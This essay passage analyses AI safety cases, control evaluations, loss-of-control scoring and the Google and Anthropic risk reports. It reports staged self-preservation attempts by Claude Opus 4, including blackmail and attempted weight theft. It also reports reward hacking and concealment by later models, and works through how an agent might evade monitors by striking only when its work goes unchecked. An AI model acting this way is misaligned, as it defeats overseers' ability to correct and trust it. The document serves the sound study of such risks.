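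The company's next option, harm inability, is to concede that the agent might scheme but argue that it couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Testers start from the outcomes they want to rule out, identify the abilities each would require, and set tasks that measure those abilities. Many of the tests already exist because developers check whether their models could help criminals with hacking or weapons. Balesni and colleagues add three abilities that matter more for scheming: sabotaging AI systems, sabotaging AI research, and persuading powerful individuals to take extreme actions. If the agent does badly on all of these tests even after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, the company can argue that the agent's motives don't matter.

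The imaginary agent fails here too. When testers simulate its job and tell it to corrupt the data, it succeeds about half the time. This problem is probably common among useful agents, because the knowledge needed to do a job well is often enough to do it badly on purpose. An agent that can build a good dataset, for example, knows a lot about what would ruin one. Harm inability suits an agent that does AI research much less well than it suits a model whose work has little to do with the harm in question, such as a customer-service model that an assessor fears might design a virus.

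Claims of inability also differ in scope. Clymer and colleagues use "inability" for systems that couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Balesni and colleagues also allow a claim limited to one setting. In their example, a superhumanly persuasive model is harmless if it only sorts items into categories and has nowhere to write out its reasoning. The narrower claim is easier to establish, but it no longer applies once someone gives the model another job.

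This leaves harm control, the argument that safeguards would stop the agent even if it tried to cause harm and had the skill. A team of testers attacks the safeguards, the developers strengthen them, and a judge decides when the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, the final safeguards miss about 1.5% of attempts to corrupt the data. Half of the missed attempts fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so its chance of success is about 0.75%, down from 50% without safeguards, and the judge accepts this. The numbers are invented, and some of the safeguards relied on techniques that nobody had validated as of 2024.

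The weakest point is the comparison between the testers and the AI. If the testers are worse than the agent at finding holes, their failure to find any proves little. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the testers are better, though they give reasons to think so for now. Testers can attack repeatedly and learn from each failure, while an agent that fails will probably be caught. Testers can also study security arrangements that the agent has never seen. These advantages should shrink as models improve, and it's unclear whether testers could stay ahead of a very capable one.

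Testers also need an incentive to look hard for flaws. A company that wants to release a model has an interest in its testers finding none, so Balesni and colleagues suggest paying them partly according to the flaws they find and bringing in outsiders. The safeguards must also remain as effective after the test as they were during it. Reviewers tend to pay less attention after months of seeing nothing wrong, and someone who stole the model could run it without any safeguards.

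### How the two frameworks fit together

Clymer and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, sorted the arguments slightly differently. Scheming inability and harm inability both correspond roughly to their inability category, harm control to control, and the alignment argument to trustworthiness. Their fourth category, deference, is for a time when AI systems are too complex for people to assess. Developers would then rely on AI advisers to judge whether other systems are safe, much as regulators rely on human experts. But they would first need to show that the advisers were trustworthy, so a developer who had avoided questions of motive until then would have to answer them.

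Both frameworks are early sketches. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, for how much confidence they could give, and for how well they would work on very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three. They also recommended that reviewers consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case. Balesni and colleagues wrote that many of the assumptions they listed had not yet been confidently satisfied by anyone. Since then Google has done much of what the frameworks describe, beginning with the argument that a system is unable to act against its overseers.

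### Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. For misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI to do damage, the plan starts with an inability safety case. The company decides what abilities a criminal would need from the model and tests for them. If the model lacks these abilities, it needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards, and testers try to break them.

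For misalignment, the paper starts with motive. The first line of defence is to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals. In the second, the company assumes that this training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its work.

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended inability arguments to misalignment in the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case. They considered severe harm through sabotage of code, research or decisions. They built tests for stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities that the safety case treats as necessary.

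In a stealth test, the model has to achieve an objective without raising suspicion. In one example, it acts as a customer-service agent that could work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In a situational awareness test, the model has to work out facts about its own setup and use them. In one of these, the task requires a longer output than the model's settings allow. A high score shows that the model has the skill being tested, but the tests don't measure whether it would behave this way without being asked.

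Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). These results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, although Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on one of the stealth tests. Google concluded that the model was still below the level at which it might seriously undermine human control.

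Outside testers also examined Gemini 3 Pro's propensities and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts reviewed the finding and accepted that users might occasionally meet deceptive behaviour, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Google therefore judged the model safe enough based on its limited capability, despite evidence of a bad tendency.

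That judgement was reasonable if the tests measured the right skills, but if they didn't, the company had little else to rely on. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared AI companies' tests, had noted that Google's tests in this area covered capabilities but not propensities.

Google treats these tests as early warnings that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. That works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that general ability won't leap suddenly as developers gradually put in more computing power and research. They don't assume that progress will be slow, so the company may have to test often. If ability does leap, a model could go from harmless to dangerous between tests.

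Google has given the tests more weight over time. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called Google's approach to misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which Google could no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control without extra safeguards. Google accepts the risk from a model below all the framework's levels because the model should lack the necessary abilities. Once a model reaches the stealth and awareness level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. At this stage, but not before, it may consider the model's propensities as well as the safeguards, and it can accept a model that is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

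By August 2026 the situational awareness half of the inability argument looked weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness and about the same on stealth. The model could tell when it was in a test but couldn't get past the test's restrictions, and Google judged that it had not reached the capability level. If models keep improving at situational awareness, the argument will depend almost entirely on their lack of stealth, the part outside reviewers found least convincing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, covers AI control and includes an alignment assessment alongside its assessments of capability levels.

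### What passing a control-style evaluation means

In a control-style evaluation, testers follow the military planners' advice by assuming the worst motive and measuring how often the safeguards would fail. Suppose the agent that produces training data passes with its 0.75% figure. The company then knows that if the agent tried to corrupt the data, and was no better at it than the testers, it would succeed less than once in a hundred attempts. The company still doesn't know whether the agent would try, what harms the testers didn't consider, or what would happen after someone weakened the safeguards to save time.

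The figure also covers only one agent. If the company ran 100 such agents and each made an independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 53%. Catching the first agent should lead the company to stop the others, which would lower the risk considerably, but only if it acts before they make their attempts. A fast response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as a reliable alarm.

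The company learns just as little about motive from a failed evaluation. An honest agent and a treacherous one with the same skills would get the same result, because the testers make both act hostile.

### Likelihood and cost

Critics object that a worst-case assumption doesn't show how likely the worst case is. Defenders can reply that the result is useful because it doesn't depend on that likelihood. Since an agent might not try to cause the harm, the real risk of it doing so deliberately can't be higher than the risk measured by assuming it will try. A company that finds a 0.75% risk acceptable doesn't need to settle what the agent's goals are.

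The reply works well when the measured risk is low. When the risk is high, the company has to decide whether to spend money on better safeguards, withdraw the agent or carry on, and to decide that it needs some idea of how likely the agent is to try to act against its overseers. A bank designs its tills on the assumption that any cashier might steal, but it doesn't close every branch where a determined cashier could get away with it.

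Safeguards also reduce how much useful work an agent gets done. Balesni and colleagues deliberately leave this and the rate of false alarms out of their example, because a safety case only has to show that the agent is safe. By that standard, a safeguard that blocked everything the agent produced would be perfect. A company that wants to use the agent also has to consider the engineers' time, and it may be tempted to relax the safeguards once they become a nuisance.

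Control looks less burdensome, though, if the alternative is not using the agent at all. A company that can neither show that an agent is harmless nor trust its goals may still be able to use it under supervision. The company can also match the safeguards to the stakes, checking changes to live systems closely and drafts of documents hardly at all. Google's 2026 framework similarly calls for safeguards in proportion to the expected impact of a model's risk.

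### Whether control addresses the wrong danger

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Control research mostly concerns early powerful AIs that might scheme against their developers. Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to happen because developers ask those AIs how to align much stronger ones, get research that looks convincing but is wrong, and build the stronger systems without noticing the errors. This could happen without any of the early AIs scheming, so safeguards against scheming could all work and still not prevent it.

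One reply is that the two dangers overlap. Balesni and colleagues include sabotage of safety research among the threats they want to prevent, and a deliberately flawed study may look much like a carelessly flawed one. A reviewer who checks an agent's research for sabotage may also find honest mistakes. The overlap is limited, however. Testers can measure how often reviewers catch planted flaws, but Wentworth is worried about flaws that nobody involved knows how to recognise. Debate, the training method Buhl and colleagues hope to use in their alignment safety case, addresses that problem more directly than control does.

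Defenders can also say that control gives developers more time to work on the harder problem, if it lets them get useful work from early AIs without giving those AIs a chance to do serious damage. If developers catch an AI scheming, they will also have evidence that could persuade others to slow down. Wentworth's argument allows for some work on control, and mainly concerns how much of the field's limited effort should go into it.

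The disagreement depends partly on how dangerous honest mistakes are. Shah and colleagues think AI mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already works well against mistakes. But they define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, and their example is an AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An engineer will soon find out about the power line, but a mistaken theory of how to align a superintelligence might look fine until someone builds one, so the record of ordinary engineering is a weak answer to Wentworth.

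## The case for combining motive, means and opportunity

An agent can carry out a deliberate harmful act only if it would try, has the skill to succeed and gets the chance. Researchers who favour a combined assessment therefore want to examine all three before anyone decides what to do about an agent.

A combined assessment avoids the one-sided advice of the two assessors who disagreed about the company's coding agent. It could also catch an agent that both of them would pass. A slight tendency to cheat, fair programming skills and a reviewer who skims the agent's work might not look alarming separately. Combining the factors also helps the company decide what to change, since an agent's access is usually quicker to fix than its goals.

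Huang and colleagues note that METR's 2026 frontier risk report and a risk report from Anthropic also framed the danger in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Huang and colleagues go further by quantifying the idea.

### Scoring 13 models

Huang and colleagues use a framework with three factors, which they divide into 13 aspects and measure with 29 tasks. Misaligned motive is a model's pursuit of goals that diverge from what people intend. Harm-enabling capability is its ability to carry out the actions those goals require, and monitoring evasion is its ability to continue those actions despite being watched.

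| Factor | Aspects | Number of tasks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) | 10 | Choose between an AI and an equally competent person |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 8 | Fix real faults in software |
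| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 | Work out whether the current setting is training, testing or real use |

Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect and then the aspects within each factor. They multiply the three results to get a loss-of-control score:

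LoC = *M* × *C* × *E*.

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.14, the product of the three. The score is for comparing models, and doesn't mean that this one has a 14% chance of escaping control. As in Singer's formula for threats between states, the product is zero if any factor is zero.

The 13 models came from eight companies and scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Capability alone did not determine their ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure in later simulations, which Huang and colleagues attributed to monitoring evasion. Most models were good at noticing their circumstances, including any monitoring, with an average of 0.71 for situational awareness, but far fewer acted on what they noticed, with averages of 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational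 awareness but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against the monitor. Testing only for awareness would have missed that difference, which is a good argument for looking at more than one factor.

### Predicting failures in simulations

To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios and made 20 versions of each, changing only surface details. They ran the resulting 400 cases in sealed-off environments. In one scenario, an agent judges the work of two programs, a faultless conventional one and an error-prone one based on AI, and can get the conventional program shut down by repeatedly rejecting its work. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and another model, GPT-4.1, failed to catch it.

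Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. Huang and colleagues also compared each model in each of 20 scenarios, using scores for only the aspects that the scenario involved. Across these 260 pairs, the correlation fell to 0.57. Squaring the correlations shows that the scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the first comparison and 32% in the second. Some drop is expected, because averaging over 400 cases smooths out chance. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a company, which usually wants to know whether a particular agent will misbehave in a particular job.

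The study covers only thirteen models, so its estimate of the correlation is imprecise. If the models were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. But five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two come from DeepSeek, and models from one company tend to share methods and training data. If the study amounted to eight independent observations, one per company, the interval would widen to between 0.33 and 0.97. The score probably does track failures in these simulations, but it isn't yet clear how closely. Huang and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

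Each scenario also combines one aspect from each factor, so the scenarios are built from the same aspects that are supposed to predict how models behave in them. The researchers decided in advance which harmful actions would reflect those aspects. For example, a model that chooses power on a questionnaire is then tested in a scenario meant to bring out power-seeking. Some correlation would be likely even if the 13 aspects had little to do with how people would really lose control of an AI.

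Huang and colleagues can point out that they based the scenarios on behaviour documented in earlier studies. The scenarios also do more than repeat the motive tasks, because all ten of those tasks are question-and-answer, while the scenarios are long jobs with real tools. A stricter test would use scenarios written by people who had never seen the list of aspects.

The prompts are a bigger problem, because in several scenarios they supply the motive. One prompt gives the agent a grand title and states that controlling training amounts to controlling superintelligence. Another includes the forbidden act among the agent's instructions. An agent that complies may simply be too obedient, with no goals of its own that conflict with its overseers'. The company would still want to know this, since a criminal could write the same instructions, but it would learn little about what the agent would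 do with an ordinary prompt. Huang and colleagues accept that the field needs more realistic simulations. To solve this problem, someone would also need to run the scenarios without the suggestive prompts and compare the results.

Some of the motive tasks are only loosely related to acting against overseers. One of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which most overseers would welcome. Sycophancy was one of the two highest-scoring aspects of motive, and one of its tasks measures how soon a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. A model may therefore get a high motive score because it is too eager to please.

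Monitoring evasion also differs somewhat from opportunity, because it is an ability of the model, whereas opportunity depends largely on the company using the model. Two companies could use the same model, with the same evasion score, and run very different risks.

### Changing the factors

More persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues tried to lower the risk in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed in 32% of the cases. It had scored above 0.3 on self-preservation, bias in favour of AI and sycophancy, so they gave it extra training on those three aspects, using examples kept separate from the test cases. Failures fell to 25%. Training on all five aspects of motive did no better and reduced the model's general ability more. Training on the worst aspect alone reduced failures only to 28%.

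Telling the monitor which aspects of evasion the model was best at reduced failures to 30%, and to 22% when combined with the three-aspect training. So a diagnosis from short question-and-answer tasks helped reduce failures in long simulated jobs, at least for one model. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the motive score captures something relevant, even if the word "motive" overstates what it measures.

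The experiment can't show that the factors multiply. The training alone cut the failure rate from 32% to 25%, and the better-informed monitor alone cut it to 30%. Using both should leave a failure rate of 23.4% if the effects multiply, or 23% if the reductions add up. The actual rate was 22%, which is too close to both predictions to favour either.

The comparison between models doesn't settle the matter either. The lowest overall score was 0.06, and a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed any of them, so each of the 13 models scored at least 0.06 on motive, capability and evasion. None lacked any of the three altogether. The claim that a deliberate act needs all three is still plausible, but it rests on logic rather than on these results.

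### An agent that chooses its moment

Risk analysts had an argument about multiplication long before anyone applied it to AI. Several methods of deciding how to protect American infrastructure from terrorists use the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that multiplying these to estimate risk can be a poor guide to spending on protection. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, restate the main objection, which is that the formula can rank risks in the wrong order because it ignores that the terms may be correlated.

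The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) came to a similar conclusion. The committee found that the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which use the formula, were close to the state of the art. It found the same formula inadequate for terrorism, where an attacker might wait until a target is unguarded.

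*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example of how this can mislead a defender. An attacker has two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, and the defender should protect heavily against B.

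Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance he learns that it won't, in which case he switches to A. Protecting against both plans now saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting against B alone saves 540,000. The defender had the right odds for each plan but hadn't allowed for what the attacker could learn.

Supporters of the formula replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples prove little about real risk analysis. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their examples don't show how large the error usually is, and a rough formula may still be better than none when the adversary knows very little.

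An AI agent could know quite a lot. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 0.01 chance that an agent is hostile. If it is, it has a 0.5 chance of carrying out a piece of sabotage when nothing stands in its way. The agent has 100 jobs to do, and 20 of them are unguarded, meaning that nobody will check the work in time. A hostile agent that strikes once, at random, gives a risk of

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001.

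If it waits for an unguarded job, the last number becomes 1 and the risk becomes

0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005.

The second risk is five times the first, although the agent's goals, its skill at sabotage and the number of unguarded jobs are the same.

The difference grows as the company improves its supervision. The agent in the middle column of the table can tell with 80% accuracy whether a job is unguarded, and it strikes on the first job that looks unguarded.

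| Unguarded jobs in 100 | Strikes at random | Right 80% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

Reducing the unguarded jobs from 20 to 1 makes the random agent 20 times less dangerous and the agent in the middle column about 13 times less dangerous. It has no effect on the agent that is always right, which needs only one unguarded job. If the company can't check everything, it can still try to make its checks hard to predict. Brown and Cox note that a patient attacker succeeds more often but has to wait longer, and in the meantime the company might retrain or replace the agent.

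The assessor's mistake was to use 0.2, the share of all jobs that are unguarded, instead of the chance that a job is unguarded given that the agent has chosen it. The National Research Council accepted that analysts could in principle multiply conditional probabilities like this one, but warned that the formula still couldn't easily represent feedback, where a choice that affects one factor also affects the others.

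This kind of feedback seems likely with AI. Huang and colleagues ran three Qwen models with and without the ability to reason before answering. Reasoning generally raised the capability scores, and it also raised the motive scores by 18% to 33%. Opportunity can affect motive too, as in Carlsmith's account of power-seeking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula omits interactions between the factors, which they leave for later work.

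The averaging may lose as much information as the multiplication. A model that scores 1 for power-seeking and 0 for the other four aspects of motive averages 0.2, the same as a model that scores 0.2 on all five, though most overseers would worry far more about the first.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's alternative, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. Control-style evaluations apply much the same idea to AI.

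Even a careful calculation is only as reliable as its least certain number, which will usually be motive. If the assessor can say only that the chance of hostility is between 0.0001 and 0.01, the risk from an agent that waits is between 0.00005 and 0.005. Someone who judges by capability would set motive to 1 and get 0.5. An assessor who combines the factors still has to find out what the agent wants, and a low guess about motive can make a very exposed system look safe.

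### Combining the factors without a formula

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI takes all three factors into account without multiplying them. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers models that could cause large-scale harm, names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. To work out how a risk might arise, they go through 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other features of how people release and use the model. These three groups correspond roughly to means, motive and opportunity. The capabilities include evading human oversight, the propensities include resisting changes to the model's goals, and the affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight.

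Propensity matches motive only loosely. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a model's tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, as its example of a propensity. A model that invents a reference is not trying to act against its overseers, but it can still do harm, and the code covers many harms that are not deliberate.

Signatories use the lists to write scenarios, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They may express the result in words or numbers, which avoids false precision, but two developers with the same evidence could reach quite different conclusions. To decide whether a loss-of-control risk is acceptable, a signatory must define levels of risk in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities. A developer could therefore consider motive when listing the dangers but leave it out of the levels on which its decision depends.

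In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research agree that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they don't think policymakers could act on one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, including whether it would need to be able to copy itself. Nobody has established the level at which each capability becomes dangerous, or how to judge several together.

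They therefore begin with three things that people can change now. The deployment context is the setting in which an AI works and the job it does there. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps choose the army's targets. Affordances are the resources and ways of acting available to the AI, and permissions are what people authorise it to do with them. For the coding agent, a connection to the live servers is an affordance, and authority to change them without review is a permission. Under this approach, the company would first ask whether the agent needs the connection. If it does, the company would work out everything the agent could do with it and grant the least authority the job requires. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

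Considering the deployment context adds the size of the harm, which motive, means and opportunity leave out. In the worked example, the chance that sabotage succeeds is 0.005 whether the agent spoils a draft or shuts down a power grid. The terrorism formula has a separate term for consequence, and the EU code calls for an estimate of severity. Huang and colleagues partly account for severity by choosing capabilities that could cause severe harm, but the product doesn't show how much damage a model could do in a particular job.

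Restricting access also protects against accidents. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to malfunction occasionally even if researchers learn to give them good goals. Multiplying motive, means and opportunity gives a risk of zero for an agent with no bad motive. This is correct for sabotage, but it leaves out accidents such as a faulty update that crashes millions of computers.

Limits on access may not last. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader permissions and more important work. They also warn that a very advanced system might manipulate badly informed users into granting it more access than it should have. To judge whether today's permissions will still apply next year, an assessor would need to know how persuasive the agent is and whether it is inclined to ask for more access.

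## How Anthropic's risk reports weigh motive and capability

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has to answer questions like these about its own agents, which its staff use heavily for coding and other work. It explains its reasoning in a series of risk reports, four of which appear in the table. In each report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe to be small and supported a claim about its models' motives with a claim about what they could hide.

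| Report | Claim about motive | Claim about capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | It has no dangerous goals that persist across interactions | It is unreliable on long tasks and can't reliably cover its tracks | Very low, but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | It has no dangerous, coherent goals | It can't undermine the tests of its alignment | Very low |
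| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It has no dangerous, coherent goals | It isn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, August 2026 | Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is unlikely | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

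Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for assessments that the company's safety policy might require of later models. They considered the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They didn't give a probability because they thought the ways this could happen were too poorly understood for them to agree on one.

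In the full text of the pilot, Anthropic (2025) makes three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions, although it may still do clearly misaligned things in rare situations.

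The evidence about goals came mainly from an audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation between people and the model. In extreme staged situations during the audit, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, or to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it nearly always described openly what it was doing, and Anthropic found no sign of a coherent hidden goal behind these episodes.

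Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 was making subtler attempts at self-preservation that testers had missed. It reasoned that a model with such modest skill would have bungled some of them, so testers would have seen a few moderately subtle attempts, but they saw only blatant ones. This inference is sensible for a model with little skill, but it would fail for a skilled one, which could hide every subtle attempt and produce the same test results.

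The same thing happens when Anthropic asks whether Opus 4 behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The model would have had to recognise them across hundreds of staged situations without ever revealing that it had, and Anthropic thought it too poor at deception to manage this. Anthropic argued that such an unreliable model could hardly keep up a pretence of being poor at deception either.

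Opus 4's unreliability could also have been fake. Anthropic argued against this on the grounds that it had trained the model hard to perform well, which would make deliberate failure difficult. A model that wanted more access would also have had little reason to look incompetent, because staff gave an unreliable model less to do. And Opus 4 fitted a pattern of gradual improvement, so its failures could be fake only if models had quickly gone from being unreliable to being reliable and able to hide it. The claim about motive therefore depends on how fast abilities grow, as Google's early-warning tests do.

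Some of the evidence didn't depend on the model's clumsiness. In two exercises, researchers trained models to be subtly misaligned, and methods like those in the audit found the problem. These successes are encouraging, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Anthropic also considered what goals training might have given Opus 4. Its main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Opus 4 sometimes did this, for example by writing code that worked only on its test cases. Anthropic looked for signs that reward hacking had led to more general deception and found none.

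The report is more cautious about harmful acts that take a single step. An agent that fails at long tasks will probably fail at a long plan to corrupt a research project, but leaking a document doesn't require much reliability. Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of its own confidential information, which was also the scenario furthest from directly causing a catastrophe.

METR worked from unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and its questions exposed a problem with the evidence. Anthropic relied partly on reading Opus 4's written reasoning, but training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. Anthropic staff had misunderstood one another about this until METR asked. A model that has learned to withhold such information there will look more innocent than it is. Anthropic reduced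 this kind of training pressure in later models, partly because of the review.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

By February 2026, Anthropic had changed the order of the argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 starts with reasons to doubt, before any testing, that the model would be dangerously misaligned: experience with earlier models, the incentives that training created, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. The report then presents an alignment assessment, which found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Finally, it argues that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine that assessment.

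The argument from training incentives bears most directly on motive, because it doesn't require the model to have behaved honestly in a test. If nothing in training rewarded sabotage or a long-term plan, a model is less likely to have learned to want either. But Mallen and Shlegeris pointed out that training can reward a schemer as much as a model with the intended goals. Experience with earlier models counts in Opus 4.6's favour only if somebody would have noticed misalignment in those models.

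The pilot's first claim, unreliability on complex tasks, had by now become one of the reasons for thinking that the model couldn't undermine its assessment. This is a natural way to adapt the argument to better models, since an agent may be able to carry out a long project and still be unable to fool a large and varied set of tests. But it also means that a model capable of serious harm may be safe only because the tests are right about its goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the first to cover the whole company, uses the same set of claims.

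In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR considered some of the supporting claims weak but accepted the report's conclusion, partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Weeks of public use involve far more conversations than any audit, so they are good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often. They are weaker evidence that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity. The pilot acknowledged this exception but added that waiting in this way would take implausibly strong reasoning and awareness from the models of the time. Most users also can't give an agent anything like the access it has inside Anthropic. And a company doesn't have this evidence when it first decides whether to release a model,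 and never gets it for a model it doesn't release.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, examines training in more detail, including the tasks the model trained on and the company's monitoring of its training data. It also looks separately at three abilities: reasoning that doesn't show in the model's written output, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

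In a corrected version of the update, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had also actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic still believed that Mythos Preview had no dangerous coherent goals and that its skill at deception was too limited to invalidate the evidence.

The rare cases of concealment can support either side. They show that Anthropic's methods can catch a model hiding something, which the argument depends on, but also that models of this kind sometimes try to hide things. The cases that investigators found are also likely to be the least skilful ones. In the pilot, the bad behaviour was open, and this was one of the main reasons for thinking there was nothing worse behind it. That reason was weaker for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic rated the risk higher than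 for its previous models, though still "very low".

### The August 2026 formula

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, which the company planned to use internally but not release. The report also gives the argument a formal structure.

The basic unit in Anthropic's risk reports is a misaligned computation, which happens inside a model in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. That person might find it unethical, illegal, or contrary to the constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it. Honest mistakes and sloppy work don't count.

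Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from such computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists, often because it has seen examples. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model across a broad range of situations, so testers should have a good chance of seeing it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. The formula adds up the risk from all three:

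*R* = *P*₁*H*₁*U*₁ + *P*₂*H*₂*U*₂ + *P*₃*H*₃*U*₃.

For each kind of misalignment, *P* is the probability that it occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that goes unmitigated. Motive mostly affects *P*. The model's skills, access and supervision affect both *H* and *U*, because they change how much harm it could do and how much the safeguards would stop. Unlike the score that Huang and colleagues calculated, the formula includes the size of the harm.

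| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Rated jointly with probability | Low |

"Severe" means the misalignment could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or deliberately undermine it. It could plant hidden flaws in code or in training data to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or set up a lasting rogue deployment inside it. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

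Two further claims cover what the formula leaves out. The first is that the list of eight routes is sufficient, and the second is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

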